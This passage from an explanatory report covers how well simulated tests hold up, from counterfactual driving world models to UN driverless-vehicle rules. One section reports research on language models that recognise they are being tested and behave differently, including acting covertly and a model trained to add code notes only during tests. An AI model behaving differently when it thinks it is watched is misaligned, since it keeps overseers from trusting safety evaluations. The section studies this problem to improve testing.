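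The team created 186 cases and ran each of them three times in CARLA. The first run was the recorded drive, in which another vehicle made a manoeuvre such as pulling out of a side street. In the second, which provided the true counterfactual, the car under study sped up, slowed down or stopped, while everything else happened as before. The third had the same change in driving but left out the other vehicle's manoeuvre.

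They scored each predicted video from 0 to 1, where 0 means it matched the run without the manoeuvre, 1 means it matched the true counterfactual, and 0.5 means it was equally similar to both. They also tried a simple fix that copies what the camera recorded into the new viewpoint and lets the world model fill in the rest.

| World model | Usual method | Recorded pixels moved to the new viewpoint | Full repair |
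|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A second way of measuring similarity gave the same pattern. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the recorded pixels, while the completion step mostly made the video look better. Because the usual method scored low, an investigator shouldn't use its videos to decide whether a crash would have happened if the car had braked. The low scores aren't evidence that the models represent traffic incorrectly, because the method didn't give them the necessary information.

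The benchmark covers only one second after the change, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. Zhang and colleagues argue that other drivers would hardly have time to react in that second. For longer predictions, a tester would also need to know whether other road users react realistically in the model.

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested such reactions in world models that predict road users' movements rather than video. These models normally control everyone in the scene, including the self-driving car. The team forced that car to follow its recorded path and checked whether the simulated traffic became less realistic. In one scene, the self-driving car stopped for a yellow light, but the simulated vehicle behind it didn't react and ran into it. A planner that learned to drive in this simulator would have an incentive not to stop at junctions.

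The standard realism score leaves out some of the road users that matter most to the self-driving car. The team added them using human labels that Roelofs and colleagues had collected. For the model TrafficBots V1.5, forcing the car's path changed the realism score by an average of 0.042 for the road users who mattered, 68% more than the 0.025 change for the standard set.

The next table uses the standard set. Its last column shows how often realism fell by more than 0.05 when the car followed its recorded path.

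| Model | Realism score | Scenes with a clear fall in realism |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5, retrained | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but was more than twice as likely to have trouble with a car it didn't control. Schofield and colleagues suggest that a model that controls all road users can learn to give them futures that fit together, which breaks down when one of them acts independently. SMART learned from recorded traffic without this full control. Retraining TrafficBots with a random 10% of road users following their recorded paths more than halved the problem and hardly affected the realism score.

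A recorded path is a convenient test because we know how real traffic responded to it. A new planner will often drive differently, and the recordings don't show how traffic would have reacted to that. SMART's good result therefore makes it a better candidate for a test bed, but doesn't establish that its simulated traffic would react correctly to every planner.

### Systems that recognise a test

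Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models in September 2026 by showing them transcripts of tests and of real use, and asking questions such as whether the interaction was for a practical purpose or an assessment. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of three large developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

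Part of such a score can reflect which model wrote the transcripts rather than how well the rater distinguishes tests from real use. Every model in the comparison rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Differences between the writing models explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real interactions, when they should have explained none. A benchmark whose real transcripts come mostly from one model can therefore give a misleading picture of how well models recognise tests. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

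These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about being tested during ordinary work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in their written reasoning in less than 5% of cases in every condition. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activations indicated that it was considering the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

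The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that three models carried out the requested task in 15% to 30% of cases where they seemed aware of a test, compared with 39% to 46% of other cases. However, the cases where they seemed aware also included more hypothetical scenarios, which could explain some of the difference.

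Interventions provide better evidence of whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. It also describes a positive control, a model trained to add certain notes to its code only during tests. When researchers shifted the model's internal activations towards those typical of real use, it added fewer notes. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Recognising a test can affect behaviour, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

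*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

In the transport formula, z is whether the model recognises a situation as a test, which may happen often in tests and rarely in real use. If a model recognises every test, the tester has no data on what it does when it doesn't recognise one, so reweighting cannot help. Randomising the other factors doesn't solve this either, because it measures their effects only in situations that look like tests.

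Recognition can even reverse the sign of a measured effect. Suppose a tester adds a threat to a scenario to see whether it makes a model misbehave, but the threat also makes the scenario look more artificial. The numbers here are invented:

| | Runs recognised as a test | Misbehaviour when recognised | Misbehaviour when not recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the threat | 20% | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |
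| With the threat | 80% | 2% | 7% | 3.0% |

The threat increases misbehaviour in both kinds of run, but the overall rate falls because the model recognises more runs as tests. If real use never looked like a test, the threat would raise misbehaviour from 5% to 7%.

Findings that a model rarely misbehaves, or that a sensitive factor has no effect, are the most vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested. The near-zero average effect of names in the hiring test at Malt would be less reassuring if the model had recognised the profiles as an audit, although there is no evidence that it did. Findings of bad behaviour may also not hold in the real world. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences.

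An AI system may behave differently if it recognises that a scenario is a test. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring how easily a system can recognise each version of a scenario as a test, and by checking whether an effect changes as the scenarios become more realistic. Li and colleagues recommend reporting these measurements alongside safety test results. Conventional driving planners are less likely to have any concept of a test, but they can still respond differently to rendered and real images, which creates the same gap between simulated and real-world results.

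### Official requirements for virtual tests

Regulators of automated driving now require evidence that virtual tests are credible. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor their vehicles in use and report on their safety. Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

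The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation in the same week. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the proposal, which requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-road tests. Draft guidance explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations.

How much this validation supports causal conclusions depends on what manufacturers compare. Cornish and colleagues' argument implies that a simulator can reproduce recorded traffic well and still be wrong about what happens when a car does something unusual. A stronger check would be to repeat some of the simulator's interventions on a test track. For example, manufacturers could move a dummy pedestrian into the road at the same distance and speed as in the simulation, and compare the car's responses. Monitoring cars after release can show whether the predicted failure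 rates were right and how often each condition occurs on real roads, which gives P*(z).

For medical models, Cornish and colleagues point to V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME. It bases the assessment of a model's credibility on the risk involved and considers factors such as the quality of the source code and the form of the equations. They see a significant gap between such guidelines and a procedure for testing a real digital twin, and they offer their statistical test as one way to help close it. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, was similarly cautious about the new UN rules on automated driving. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".
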